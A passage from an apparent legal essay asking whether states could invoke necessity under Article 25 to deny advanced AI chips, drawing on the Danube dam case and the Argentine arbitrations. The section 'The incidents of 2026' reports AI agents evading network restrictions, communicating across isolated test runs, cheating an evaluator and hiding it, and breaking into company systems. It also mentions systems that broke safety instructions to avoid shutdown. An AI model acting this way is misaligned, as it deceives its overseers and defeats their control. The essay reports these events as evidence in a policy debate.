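More than 500 wells on an island below Nagymaros supplied most of the water for Budapest, a city of two million people, a fifth of Hungary's population. Dredging had damaged the riverbed around the island, and the bed had begun to recover after the dredging stopped in 1980. Dams in Germany and Austria had cut the Danube's supply of sediment and caused erosion near Bratislava, as Slovakia itself had told the Court. Herczegh concluded that a dam at Nagymaros would do the same to the stretch above Budapest. Nobody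 could predict how much water the wells would lose, or whether the loss would take five years or ten, but they were certain to lose some.

Herczegh also thought the majority's approach to timing made no sense. Without the dam there was no peril, and once the dam was standing there would be damage rather than a peril. If Hungary had to wait until the harm was close, it would have to finish the dam and then watch the wells dry up. He wrote that states have a duty to prevent harm, not merely to repair it.

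Denying states would certainly quote this. If nobody could stop an uncontrollable AI system once it existed, a rule that made states wait for one before acting would be useless. They could argue that a peril is imminent when the last chance to avert it is about to pass, as some governments have argued about self-defence against an expected attack. *AI explained*, UN India's summary of the UN scientific panel's work on AI, similarly warns that effective global governance is still possible but may not remain so for long.

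The Court's wording is against them, because the Court considered how near the harm was, not how long the opportunity to act would last. Russia's 1893 ban on sealing, one of the International Law Commission's examples of necessity, offers some support. Russia acted because the hunting season was about to open, and it told Britain that its measures were "essentially precautionary". But Russia knew that hunters were coming and that they would kill seals, so there was no uncertainty about how the harm would occur.

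The rest of the dissent is of limited help to denying states. Herczegh thought that Hungary had met the existing standard of proof at Nagymaros, and he did not ask for a lower one. At Dunakiliti, where the damage was further off, he found the plea "debatable" and would only have reduced Hungary's responsibility. His confidence about Nagymaros also came from experience with other dams on the same river. No series of AI systems has escaped human control and caused catastrophes, so there is no comparable record for predicting what the next system will do.

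### What the evidence on AI proves

Surveys show that many people who work on AI take the danger seriously. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent.

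A court could accept these answers as proof that the fear is sincere and reasonable, but they are poor proof of the peril itself. There are no past cases from which a respondent could derive a figure of 5 per cent. The figures also predate the systems of 2026, although it is hard to say whether a new survey would raise or lower them. The denied state's lawyers would also point out that a researcher who gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe thinks it will probably not happen.

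Scientific assessments should carry more weight because they have to set out evidence. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control was. At a session about the report later that month, described in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio acknowledged deep uncertainty. He singled out AI agents, which can work for long periods with access to passwords and the internet, as a growing risk because people oversee them less.

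The most authoritative source is probably the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. They serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for the UN, but a state denied the technology could hardly dismiss them as experts working for the states denying it. The panel wrote in its preliminary report in July 2026 that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow instructions, and noted that systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

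This is a serious warning, but "may" only expresses possibility. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, was similarly careful when he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The Hungarian Academy of Sciences said something very similar about the dams. In both cases the scientists could not rule out disaster and considered that a good reason to worry. In the dam case, the Court held that such uncertainty was not enough to prove a grave and imminent danger.

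The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make decisions but may be too late by the time they have it. Under the 1997 judgment, that dilemma disadvantages the state that wants to break its obligations.

### The incidents of 2026

The events of summer 2026 are better evidence, because they happened outside a controlled experiment. In September, the UN panel described them in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions. They communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the computer systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

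In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. After this, a state would have little difficulty proving that AI agents can evade their developers' controls.

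But Article 25 would require denying states to prove a danger to an essential interest, and the actual damage was small. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or software, and said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. Even 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* accepts that incidents of this kind have not yet caused significant damage. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has regarded loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 and thinks a global catastrophe could come within one to ten years. One year is surely near enough to count as imminent if somebody could prove the danger, but "could", like "may", expresses only a possibility.

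The UN panel did not establish a link between the incident and a future catastrophe. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would remain controllable. This approach is scientifically sound and fair to both sides, but it would not help states that invoke necessity in court. Those states have to prove the peril, so they lose if its existence remains uncertain.

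Experts also dispute what went wrong. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the breach mainly as a fault in the models when it should have looked harder at the company's oversight. The distinction makes no legal difference in one respect, since a careless company can endanger a country as badly as a misaligned model can. But the objection would help a denied state argue that ordinary security measures and corporate liability could deal with the danger. The panel also said that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity.

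The denied state, which may have no frontier laboratory of its own, would also point out that all this happened at an American company. For a catastrophe to start on its territory, it would have to obtain the chips, train a system at or beyond the frontier, lose control of the system and fail to contain it. The Commission excludes a peril that is merely "contingent", and each of these steps is a contingency. Denying states could answer that the peril comes from frontier AI development everywhere, and that every new developer adds to it. They would then have to explain why their own laboratories, which are much closer to producing such a system, should be allowed to continue.

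On the evidence available in December 2026, a court would probably find that loss of control is a real possibility that competent scientists have good reason to fear, but it would be unlikely to find a catastrophe "clearly established".

### A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone

Suppose frontier AI development has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 820 million lives, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War.

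Now suppose that a cracked dam is certain to fail next month and kill 10,000 people in the country downstream. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, 82,000 times smaller than in the previous example. Yet the downstream country would find it much easier to prove a grave and imminent peril, because Article 25 requires a state to prove that a peril exists and includes no instruction to multiply the size of the harm by its probability.

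The denying states could reply that the 10 per cent chance is itself the peril. The Court accepted that a peril is a kind of risk. If someone points a gun at you with one bullet in its ten chambers, you are in peril even though you will probably survive.

This argument works well when there is a reliable way to measure the chance of harm. In February 2025 NASA calculated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and within days new observations reduced that to almost zero. If observations had instead established a 10 per cent chance of a large asteroid striking within a month, a court would be very unlikely to dismiss the danger as a mere possibility.

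A 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe is a judgment, and other well-informed people reach very different ones. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the expected loss would be about 31 million lives, and at the AI researchers' median of 5 per cent it would be 410 million. The second figure is on the high side, because the researchers' question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose power. A court would have to choose between such estimates before it could calculate an expected loss, and in 1997 the Court avoided choosing between rival scientists even when they disagreed about a riverbed.

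### Whether higher stakes should mean less proof

All these numbers are enormous, so it may seem perverse for a court to care which one is right. A court could read Article 25 as requiring less proof of a peril from a state when the harm would be worse. No court has done so, but there is a good argument for it.

Neither the Court nor the Commission fixed a probability. The Commission wrote only that the state must clearly establish the peril on the evidence reasonably available, and it accepted that some uncertainty would remain. How clear the evidence must be could reasonably depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If Hungary had waited for five years of monitoring and the wells had then begun to fail, it could have paid to treat river water instead. After human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, pay compensation or hear the case. Extinction could be proved only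 once it happened, so a strict standard would rule out the plea for the worst harm that anyone can suffer, even though the Commission and the Court both explained necessity as a way to stop strict compliance with the law from producing extreme injustice.

Domestic courts sometimes reason this way. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A state that withholds chips might add that its breach is mild compared with the danger, and that the Commission describes necessity as breaking an obligation "of lesser weight or urgency".

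The Court treated gravity and certainty as separate conditions, and said that a state must satisfy all the conditions together. It rejected Hungary's plea "without prejudging" how grave the perils were. If great harm could make up for weak proof, the Court would have had to assess the harm first. Hand's formula is also a weak analogy, because it defines how careful people must be in their own activities and does not entitle them to break their promises to others.

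A proportional test would also have no obvious stopping point. A one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of 820,000 lives, and most governments could find an expert willing to estimate the risk of some foreign technology at that level. A state denied AI could also plead necessity for breaking the rules that kept it from obtaining the technology, arguing that AI would cure diseases that kill millions of its people or that without AI it faces a risk of conquest. Most such disputes would never reach a court, so each government would in practice act on its own estimate. A standard that depends on guesses about tiny probabilities would undermine the rule that no state is the sole judge of its own necessity.

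The reply is the better account of current law, but it leaves room for a more modest version of the proportional reading. A court might first require the state to show how the harm would occur, with evidence that does not rest only on opinion, and then tolerate more doubt about the outcome if the harm would be irreversible. This approach would fit the more lenient paragraph of the Commission's commentary, and a state could not win merely by multiplying a guessed probability by the world's population.

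Denying states would have a much stronger case on this version if an AI system escaped from its developer and people failed for weeks to shut it down, or if laboratories in several countries agreed on how a particular training method produces systems that resist control. A statement from the UN panel that a severe loss of control was likely would also help a great deal. The panel has so far declined to give any probability, so unless the precautionary principle lowers the threshold, a denied state could defeat the plea of necessity mainly by quoting the panel.

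## The only way, and no part in causing the danger

A denying state that proved a grave and imminent peril would still have to show that its breach was the only way to avert the peril, and it would lose the plea if it had contributed to the danger. Most pleas of necessity that courts and tribunals have examined failed on at least one of these two conditions.

### What counts as another way

A state cannot plead necessity if it had any other lawful means of protecting its interest, even one that was "more costly or less convenient", according to the International Law Commission's commentary in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012). The alternative may involve working with other states or through an international organisation. In the Commission's example, a country worried about a fish stock could ask the regional fisheries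 agency to protect it. A state that must break an obligation may not go further than the danger strictly requires.

A 1995 dispute nearly tested the fisheries example. Canada thought that the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization's conservation measures were not working and that the stocks off its coast were "threatened with extinction". Its officials boarded and seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, on the high seas. Spain objected that Canada belonged to the organisation and had violated its rules. The International Court of Justice held that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether an international body still counts as another way when a state considers it ineffective. Denying states would face the same question in court about the UN.

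Courts have usually dealt with this condition briefly. In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast, and said it needed to enforce its customs law there to protect its tax revenue. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 1999 that, however essential the revenue might be, Guinea could protect it without applying its customs law in waters where it had no right to do so.

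In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice was "not convinced" that a wall along the chosen route was the only means of protecting Israel. Sloane objects that nobody had asked the Court to consider necessity and that its evidence for this finding was questionable. But the reference to the route is useful, because the Court examined the particular wall rather than whether Israel needed some kind of barrier. Denying states would likewise have to defend the particular restriction they chose, and showing that somebody had to do something about AI would not be enough.

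### Argentina's crisis

The fullest tests of both conditions came from Argentina's economic collapse. Argentina privatised its gas industry in the early 1990s. To attract foreign investment, it promised that gas companies could set tariffs in US dollars, convert them to pesos for billing, and adjust them twice a year in line with US producer prices.

By December 2001 unemployment had reached almost 25 per cent and nearly half the population lived in poverty. The central bank lost 40 per cent of its liquid reserves in the last three months of the year. After the government restricted cash withdrawals on 1 December, riots and looting broke out, tens of people died and the president resigned. In January 2002 a new government passed an Emergency Law, drafted in six days, which ended the dollar tariffs. The gas companies now had to charge frozen prices in pesos, and the peso soon lost most of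 its value.

American investors brought claims under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina, mostly before tribunals of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Argentina pleaded necessity under customary law and also relied on Article XI of the treaty, which permits measures "necessary for" public order or a state's essential security interests. Four of the five leading cases concerned gas, and the other, *Continental Casualty*, concerned an insurance company's investments.

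| Case | Was it the only way? | Had Argentina contributed? | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS*, May 2005 | No | Yes, substantially | Ruling on necessity stood, despite criticism in 2007 |
| *LG&E*, October 2006 | Yes, from December 2001 to April 2003 | Not proved | No annulment |
| *Enron*, May 2007 | No | Yes | Committee annulled the ruling on necessity in 2010 |
| *Sempra*, September 2007 | No | Yes | Committee annulled the whole award in 2010 |
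| *Continental Casualty*, September 2008 | Mostly yes, on the treaty's easier test | Not enough to matter | Award survived in 2011 |

The tribunals reached different results even though their membership overlapped. Argentina had appointed Francisco Rezek to the *CMS* tribunal, according to the ICSID award, and he also signed the *LG&E* decision. So did Albert Jan van den Berg, who later sat in *Enron*. Both therefore signed opposite conclusions about the same crisis. Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, called the split between *CMS* and *LG&E* unnecessary.

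### How the tribunals came to disagree

Much of the disagreement about "only way" concerned how broadly to describe Argentina's actions. The *CMS* tribunal heard economists suggest other policies, such as adopting the dollar as the national currency or subsidizing the people and industries worst affected. The tribunal said it was not its job to decide which policy would have been best, but it rejected the plea of necessity because Argentina had several to choose from.

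The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals reasoned that governments around the world had dealt with economic crises in many ways, so it was hard to believe that Argentina had only one. The two tribunals discussed the matter in nearly the same words, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over both, as he had in *CMS*. He later complained, in an essay that Sloane quotes, that other tribunals were "softening" necessity so much that Spain might plead it over high unemployment.

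In *LG&E* the tribunal began with an equally strict test, quoting a member of the International Law Commission who thought that a state must first exhaust every lawful means, however onerous. But it then asked whether Argentina had needed an economic recovery package at all, and found that a package was "the only means to respond to the crisis". It accepted that the government could have drafted the package in various ways, but thought that any version would have had to deal with utility tariffs and that there was no time to assess thousands of contracts one by one.

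The *CMS* reading is closer to the text, because Article 25 requires that "the act" be the only way, and the act here was the breach of a promise about gas prices. It also fits the Court's attention to the route of the wall. But it makes the plea almost impossible to win in an economic crisis, as Argentina later argued, because economists can always propose another policy. The *LG&E* reading makes the plea too easy to win, because if a state may describe its act as "responding to the crisis", there is hardly any alternative to compare it with.

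The tribunals also disagreed about Argentina's contribution to the crisis. The Commission wrote that a state loses the plea only if its contribution is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The *CMS* tribunal traced the crisis to problems in the 1980s and government policies in the 1990s. It accepted that outside events had made matters worse, but held that Argentina's part was substantial. The *LG&E* tribunal held that the investors had not proved any contribution by Argentina, and credited the government with trying to make the crisis less severe. It put the burden of proof on the investors, although the Commission had written that the state invoking an excuse must prove it.

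The tribunal in *Continental Casualty* decided the case under Article XI of the treaty and mostly avoided Article 25. It borrowed a test from trade law, under which a measure can be necessary if the state had no reasonable alternative that would have achieved the same result. Argentina won on nearly everything. On whether Argentina had contributed to the crisis, the tribunal pointed out that the International Monetary Fund and the United States had praised the policies that investors later blamed for it.

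### What the annulment committees left open

ICSID has no appeal court. A losing party can ask a committee to annul an award on a few grounds, including that the tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers or failed to give reasons, but not for an ordinary mistake of law. The *CMS* committee therefore left the ruling on necessity in place in 2007 even though it found errors in it. The *Sempra* committee, however, annulled the award on 29 June 2010, as Johnson reports in *Awards and Decisions*, because the tribunal had applied the customary test instead of the treaty's own clause. Sempra lost an award of more than 128 million dollars, although the committee did not find that Argentina's plea of necessity was valid.

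A month later the *Enron* committee annulled a 106 million dollar award on different grounds. The tribunal had found, according to the committee's decision from ICSID, that Argentina had other options and had helped to cause the crisis. The committee thought that the tribunal had accepted an economist's opinion on both points without working out what Article 25 requires. It listed questions that the tribunal should have considered:

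- Does "only way" mean that the state had literally no alternative, or only that it had none involving a less serious breach?
- Does an alternative count if it is less likely to work?
- Who decides whether there was an alternative, and may they use hindsight?
- Does a state "contribute" merely by helping to cause the danger, or must it also have been at fault?

The committee did not answer these questions. Sloane counted about twenty awards and annulment decisions on Argentina's necessity plea by 2012 and called the results "both inconsistent and confused". A state that pleaded necessity over AI could find a respectable ruling for either side of most of them.

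### What denying states could do instead

A court would probably first consider whether milder forms of denial were available. Governments that sabotaged a foreign laboratory would have to explain why they had not stopped selling it chips instead, which is often lawful. If they had stopped selling chips and a WTO panel had found a breach, the state denied the chips could point out that WTO members can waive an obligation in exceptional circumstances. Members did this in May 2003 so that countries in the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep diamonds from financing wars, could ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it. A similar waiver for AI chips would need very wide support, but the governments restricting sales would at least have to ask for one. A member can also leave the WTO on six months' notice. Hardly any government would consider that realistic, yet the Commission did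 not say how burdensome an alternative must be before it no longer counts.

Licensed access is harder to dismiss, because the United States already requires licences for advanced chips. A government could attach conditions to these licences, such as allowing inspectors to visit the data centre or limiting the size of the models the buyer trains. The denied state could instead rent computing power from a foreign company that watches for large training runs and stops them. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks, so a company would find it hard to overlook one on its own machines.

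Monitoring would be less reliable if a customer divided its work among several companies, or if better methods let a laboratory train a dangerous system with far fewer chips. But these are reasons to improve the monitoring before resorting to a total ban. Monitored access would give hospitals, universities and most businesses in the denied state nearly everything they wanted from AI. If the states imposing the ban had never offered such access, they would very probably fail the only-way test. Their case would be much stronger if they had offered it and the denied state had refused all inspection.

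Conditional licences might still breach trade law. Under the Commission's wording, the availability of an unlawful alternative would not by itself defeat the plea of necessity. But under the same commentary, a state may not do more than is strictly necessary, so a court could reject a total ban because a smaller breach would have been enough. The *Enron* committee's first question concerns the same issue.

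Safety standards would be the easiest alternative for a harmless state to accept. It could promise to test its systems and secure them against theft. If the danger is that people will misuse AI or steal it, standards could work well and governments could start at once. If the danger is that developers will lose control of a system, standards are much less useful, because nobody yet knows which tests would prove that a highly capable system is safe. Denying states could raise this objection, but their own laboratories would be working to the same inadequate standards.

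A treaty could restrict frontier AI development everywhere, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft shows that the idea is at least specific enough to negotiate. Some treaties are concluded within months, although the usual objection is that they take years. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents in September, and it came into force in October. But that convention required very little of its members, far less than a halt to frontier AI development would. A court would not expect denying states to secure a treaty, but it would expect them to make a serious attempt. In the dam case, the International Court of Justice counted it against Hungary that negotiations were under way.

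### The Security Council

The Security Council can act much faster than a treaty conference. Its decisions bind all UN members and prevail over other treaties, so states acting on its orders would need no excuse.

The closest model is Security Council Resolution 1540. President George W. Bush asked for such a resolution in September 2003, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, out of concern that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It obliges all states to deny support to private groups seeking these weapons, to make such activities a crime, and to control sensitive materials and exports. It applies even to countries that have never had these weapons and threaten nobody. Some governments complained that the Council was legislating for the world, but the Council had found a threat to peace and had enough votes to act.

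A resolution of this kind on AI could require every state to license large data centres, secure model weights and report big training runs. It would probably take effect slowly, since many governments missed the six-month deadline for their first reports under Resolution 1540 and some lacked the officials to carry it out. Resolution 1540 is also a precedent for universal safeguards rather than for denying a technology to selected countries, because it is directed at private groups and does not affect states' rights under the nuclear treaties. The Council's sanctions on North Korea are a better precedent for denial, but North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, and a harmless state has done nothing comparable.

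States that withhold chips would answer that any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. This is a good reason not to wait for the Council indefinitely, but it is less persuasive from a permanent member that has not proposed a resolution, or has vetoed someone else's. The veto also creates a difficulty for the plea of necessity, because the United States and China both have one. If they agreed to restrict frontier AI development, they could probably pass a resolution, and the plea would be neither needed nor available. If they disagreed, the Council would be blocked, but at least one of them would presumably keep building, so withholding chips from a small harmless country would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

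### Whether there is time

In *LG&E* the tribunal accepted that "time was of the essence", and denying states would argue the same. An alternative that takes ten years is useless against a danger two years away. But if the danger is that close, the restriction may also come too late to prevent it.

If scientists expect a catastrophe within a year, a country with no frontier laboratory could hardly produce a dangerous system in that time. The catastrophe would come from a laboratory that already exists, so restricting the country without one would not prevent it. If they expect the catastrophe in ten years, the country might by then have a laboratory worth worrying about, but there would also be time to negotiate a treaty, offer monitored access and go to the Security Council.

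The plea could realistically succeed only in cases between these. The state denied chips would have to be fairly close to frontier capability, for instance because a very large data centre was almost finished, and the states denying them would have to have tried the alternatives already. A country that close to the frontier may still be peaceful and law-abiding, but most countries a general chip ban would affect are far from frontier capability.

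The denying states' own laboratories raise a similar problem, because an act that doesn't safeguard the interest can't be the only way to safeguard it. Governments that let their own companies continue could plausibly argue that fewer developers means less risk, and *LG&E* did not require Argentina to prove that its recovery plan would end the crisis. But these governments could stop their own companies, which would be more effective, require nobody's consent and usually break no international obligation. If they considered that too expensive, they would be relying on a kind of cost that the Commission told states to disregard.

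### Contribution to the danger from AI

The states that can deny AI to others are mostly the ones that developed it. The United States designs most AI chips. In January 2025 President Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and that July his administration published a plan for winning the AI race that included faster permits for data centres. China's government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. If frontier AI development is a grave peril, it is hard to call either country's part in it "incidental or peripheral".

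Denying states might reply that private companies built the systems. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state does not usually answer for a private company unless it directs or controls the company's conduct. But that rule concerns who committed a breach, whereas Article 25 concerns whether the state contributed to the situation of necessity. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary could have done so "by act or omission". The *CMS* tribunal likewise counted Argentina's policies against it, although private banks, borrowers and investors had played a large part in the crisis. A government's subsidies, permits and refusal to regulate are its own conduct. The reply would be stronger from a government that had seriously tried to restrain its companies but acted too late.

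The Argentine cases also count against the reply that everyone has contributed to the danger, since researchers from all over the world invented the methods and users in almost every country pay for the products. The *CMS* tribunal found that domestic and foreign causes had combined, as they do in most economic crises, and still counted Argentina's own contribution against its plea of necessity. The *Sempra* tribunal said much the same. Besides, a country that buys chatbot subscriptions has contributed far less than one that hosts the company selling them.

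The *Enron* committee's question about fault could help denying states. The *Sempra* tribunal said the bar on contribution was meant to stop a party from profiting from "its own fault", and the *LG&E* tribunal also referred to fault. If the bar requires fault, a government could argue that it had promoted AI in good faith, to cure diseases and make people richer. But the denying states would rely on years of scientific warnings to prove the peril, and those warnings would also show that they knew of the danger while they were encouraging their companies to go faster. Stronger evidence of the peril would therefore make it harder for them to deny fault.

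The denying states would do best to stop frontier AI development at home before restricting anyone else. This would answer the charge of hypocrisy and remove the objection that they had a more effective measure available. They might still be found to have contributed to the danger, because Article 25 bars a state that "has contributed", and the *CMS* tribunal looked back over two decades and several governments. Their laboratories would also have trained the researchers and published the methods that the denied state was now using. Still, *LG&E* gives some support for crediting a government that is trying to reduce the harm, and a court would probably be reluctant to tell a state that had closed its own laboratories that it must let another country finish the work.

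The bar also faces a moral objection. Sloane asks whether NATO countries that had mishandled the break-up of Yugoslavia should therefore have had to stand by while people were killed in Kosovo. The bar looks even worse when billions of lives are at risk rather than thousands, and most of those people had no say in building AI. The Commission recognised this concern in its rule on distress, the excuse for officials saving lives in their care. It wrote that life-saving measures should have priority, and that a state loses the excuse only if the emergency is "due" to its conduct. But it chose stricter wording for necessity because it wanted to keep that plea narrow.

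The bar also applies to each state separately, so a country that had not contributed could still plead necessity on everyone's behalf. Very few such countries control anything an AI laboratory needs. The Netherlands may be the closest example. It has no leading AI laboratory, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could argue that selling a general-purpose tool is a peripheral contribution. A state denied the machines would answer that they made the chips in almost every frontier system. The Netherlands would have a better case if it had also stopped supplying the factories that make chips for American laboratories.

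## Weighing the interests of states that have done nothing wrong

A state can plead necessity against another state that has kept all its obligations, because the plea does not depend on what the other state has done. The other state's main protection is the balancing condition in Article 25. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

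### Countermeasures need an earlier breach

States that deny a technology to others would be in a stronger position if they could use countermeasures, but a state may take countermeasures only in response to another state's breach of international law, as Dias (2024) explains in a paper for the think tank Chatham House. Before taking them, a state must normally demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must end once the other state has complied. They may not breach obligations that protect fundamental human rights.

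A state's response can be unlawful even when the other state is at fault. In October 1992, after Hungary had abandoned the joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into its own canal. The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary was in breach, but found the diversion disproportionate and therefore unlawful. The International Law Commission wrote that a state also "acts at its peril" if it is mistaken about whether there was a breach at all.

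So denying states would have to name a rule that the denied state had broken. No treaty forbids frontier AI development, but they might argue that a reckless programme would violate the duty of prevention, which requires a state to use due diligence so that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. The International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change in 2025, according to SRM360, an information site on geoengineering. But a state that supervises its laboratories properly has not broken the duty.

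A rival's wrongdoing would not excuse breaches of obligations owed to other states, because countermeasures excuse a breach only as against the wrongdoer. Suppose denying states suspended their trade obligations towards a rival that had broken a rule, and also cut off an innocent neighbour so that chips could not reach the rival through it. The neighbour could still hold them responsible for breaching any trade obligations they owed it, but not for mere side effects, such as lost business with the rival's companies.

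Governments also disagree about whether a state that has not been directly injured may take countermeasures. States owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, and the Court's examples include the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. Under Article 48, any state may demand an end to a breach of such an obligation, but it is much less clear whether it may apply pressure by breaking its own obligations. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain stopped Yugoslav flights without the year's notice that an aviation agreement required, and said that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice on "moral and political grounds". The Commission listed this and several similar cases, but concluded in 2001 that the practice was sparse and involved few states, and it left the question open.

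Support has grown since then. Estonia endorsed such countermeasures in 2019 and the Netherlands in 2024, while France has rejected them. Lim and Mitchell argue in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations* that current law does not rule out these countermeasures. But they note that many developing countries did not join the Western sanctions on Russia, often while condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Chatham House still considers the matter unsettled, though it accepts that other states may, within limits, help an injured state with its own countermeasures.

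If the supporters are right, every party to a future treaty on frontier AI might be able to help enforce it against a party that cheated. Even then, no state could lawfully take countermeasures against a state that never joined the treaty and has broken no other rule.

### Two ways to read the balancing condition

Lawyers disagree about whether the condition sets a limit or requires a comparison of the two states' interests. If it sets a limit, the plea fails whenever the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the other state, however much the acting state has at stake.

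Zimbabwe pleaded necessity in *Von Pezold v Zimbabwe*, a dispute over the occupation and seizure of farms. According to Manton's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Necessity in International Law* (2016), the tribunal found in 2015 that the government had discriminated by race, which breached an obligation owed to everyone and so impaired an essential interest of the international community. Manton objects that the tribunal never explained why the impairment was serious. Export controls that single out countries are unlikely to fail for the same reason, because the International Court of Justice held in 2021 that the UN convention on racial discrimination does not cover distinctions based on current nationality.

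The drafting history and final commentary support comparing the two states' interests. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who proposed the original version of the necessity rule in 1980, would have refused the plea only if the other state had to sacrifice an interest "comparable or superior" to the one the acting state was protecting. The International Law Commission's drafting committee changed the wording, but its chairman said the new wording still implied a comparison. In the final commentary, the Commission wrote that the interest relied on "must outweigh all other considerations", on a reasonable assessment and not merely in the acting state's own view.

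Manton adds that urgency matters as well as weight. If a tsunami destroys a country's crops, the country might keep food it had promised to sell abroad. The buyer's interest in feeding its people is just as important, but its need is less urgent if it has other supplies. In close cases, Manton would require the acting state to show that its interest clearly outweighs the other's.

The choice between these readings could decide a dispute over AI. If the condition sets a limit, a state denied the technology could defeat the plea by proving serious harm to its security, even if the states invoking necessity had proved a danger to billions of lives. If a court has to compare the interests, that harm would not defeat the plea, because no single state has an interest comparable to the survival of humanity.

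The condition is better read as a comparison of interests, since it would be very odd for the law to put one country's interests above everyone's survival. But if a court simply weighed a state's interests against human survival, the condition would never protect any state in a case about extinction. A court could avoid that result by weighing the state's interests against how much the particular restriction reduces the risk of extinction.

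Some lawyers doubt that courts can make such comparisons. Charles de Visscher, a Belgian writing in 1916 while Germany occupied most of Belgium, asked where international law could find a common standard for deciding whose interests must give way. Sloane similarly argues that national legal systems have a rough ranking of values and that the international system does not. Manton replies that self-defence and countermeasures already require judgments about proportion, and that the balance in most necessity cases has been obvious. The English coast, for example, clearly mattered more than the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*. The tribunals that considered the point in the Argentine cases all found that Argentina had not seriously impaired an essential interest of the investors' home countries.

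This is a good answer for the cases that have come up so far, in which the other side had mostly lost money or property. But a state denied a technology would claim harm to its defence, its hospitals and its economic future. The dam case gives no guidance either, because the Court did not rule on this condition.

### Whether one state can plead the survival of humanity

The Commission's text lets a state rely on an interest of the international community, but this part of Article 25 may not yet be customary law. James Crawford, who led the Commission's work when it added community interests, later called the change a "progressive development", the lawyers' term for a proposal to extend the law. Little state practice supports it. The usual example is Russia's sealing ban of 1893, but Manton notes that Russia may simply have been protecting its own economic interests. One writer suggested in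 2013 that states could plead necessity for delivering aid to Syrian civilians without the Syrian government's consent, but no state appears to have made that argument.

Lawyers who write about asteroids have come closest to discussing a plea of necessity on behalf of the whole planet. A nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a large asteroid discovered late, but a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. *Planetary Defense* (2018) lists necessity among five possible ways around such obstacles, along with self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. Leiden Law Blog's *Impact of an asteroid on Earth* also discusses the need to save the planet as a possible justification. *Reacting to Near-Earth Object Impact* argues that the plea may be available if an impact is "more than likely", a standard that nobody has shown an AI catastrophe to meet.

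The comparison is also too favorable to denying states, because a successful explosion in deep space would do other countries almost no harm. If the explosion were too weak and only moved the point of impact from one country to another, the second country would hardly agree that the first had acted for humanity. A state that loses access to AI so that others may be safer is in a somewhat similar position, although it would share in the safety.

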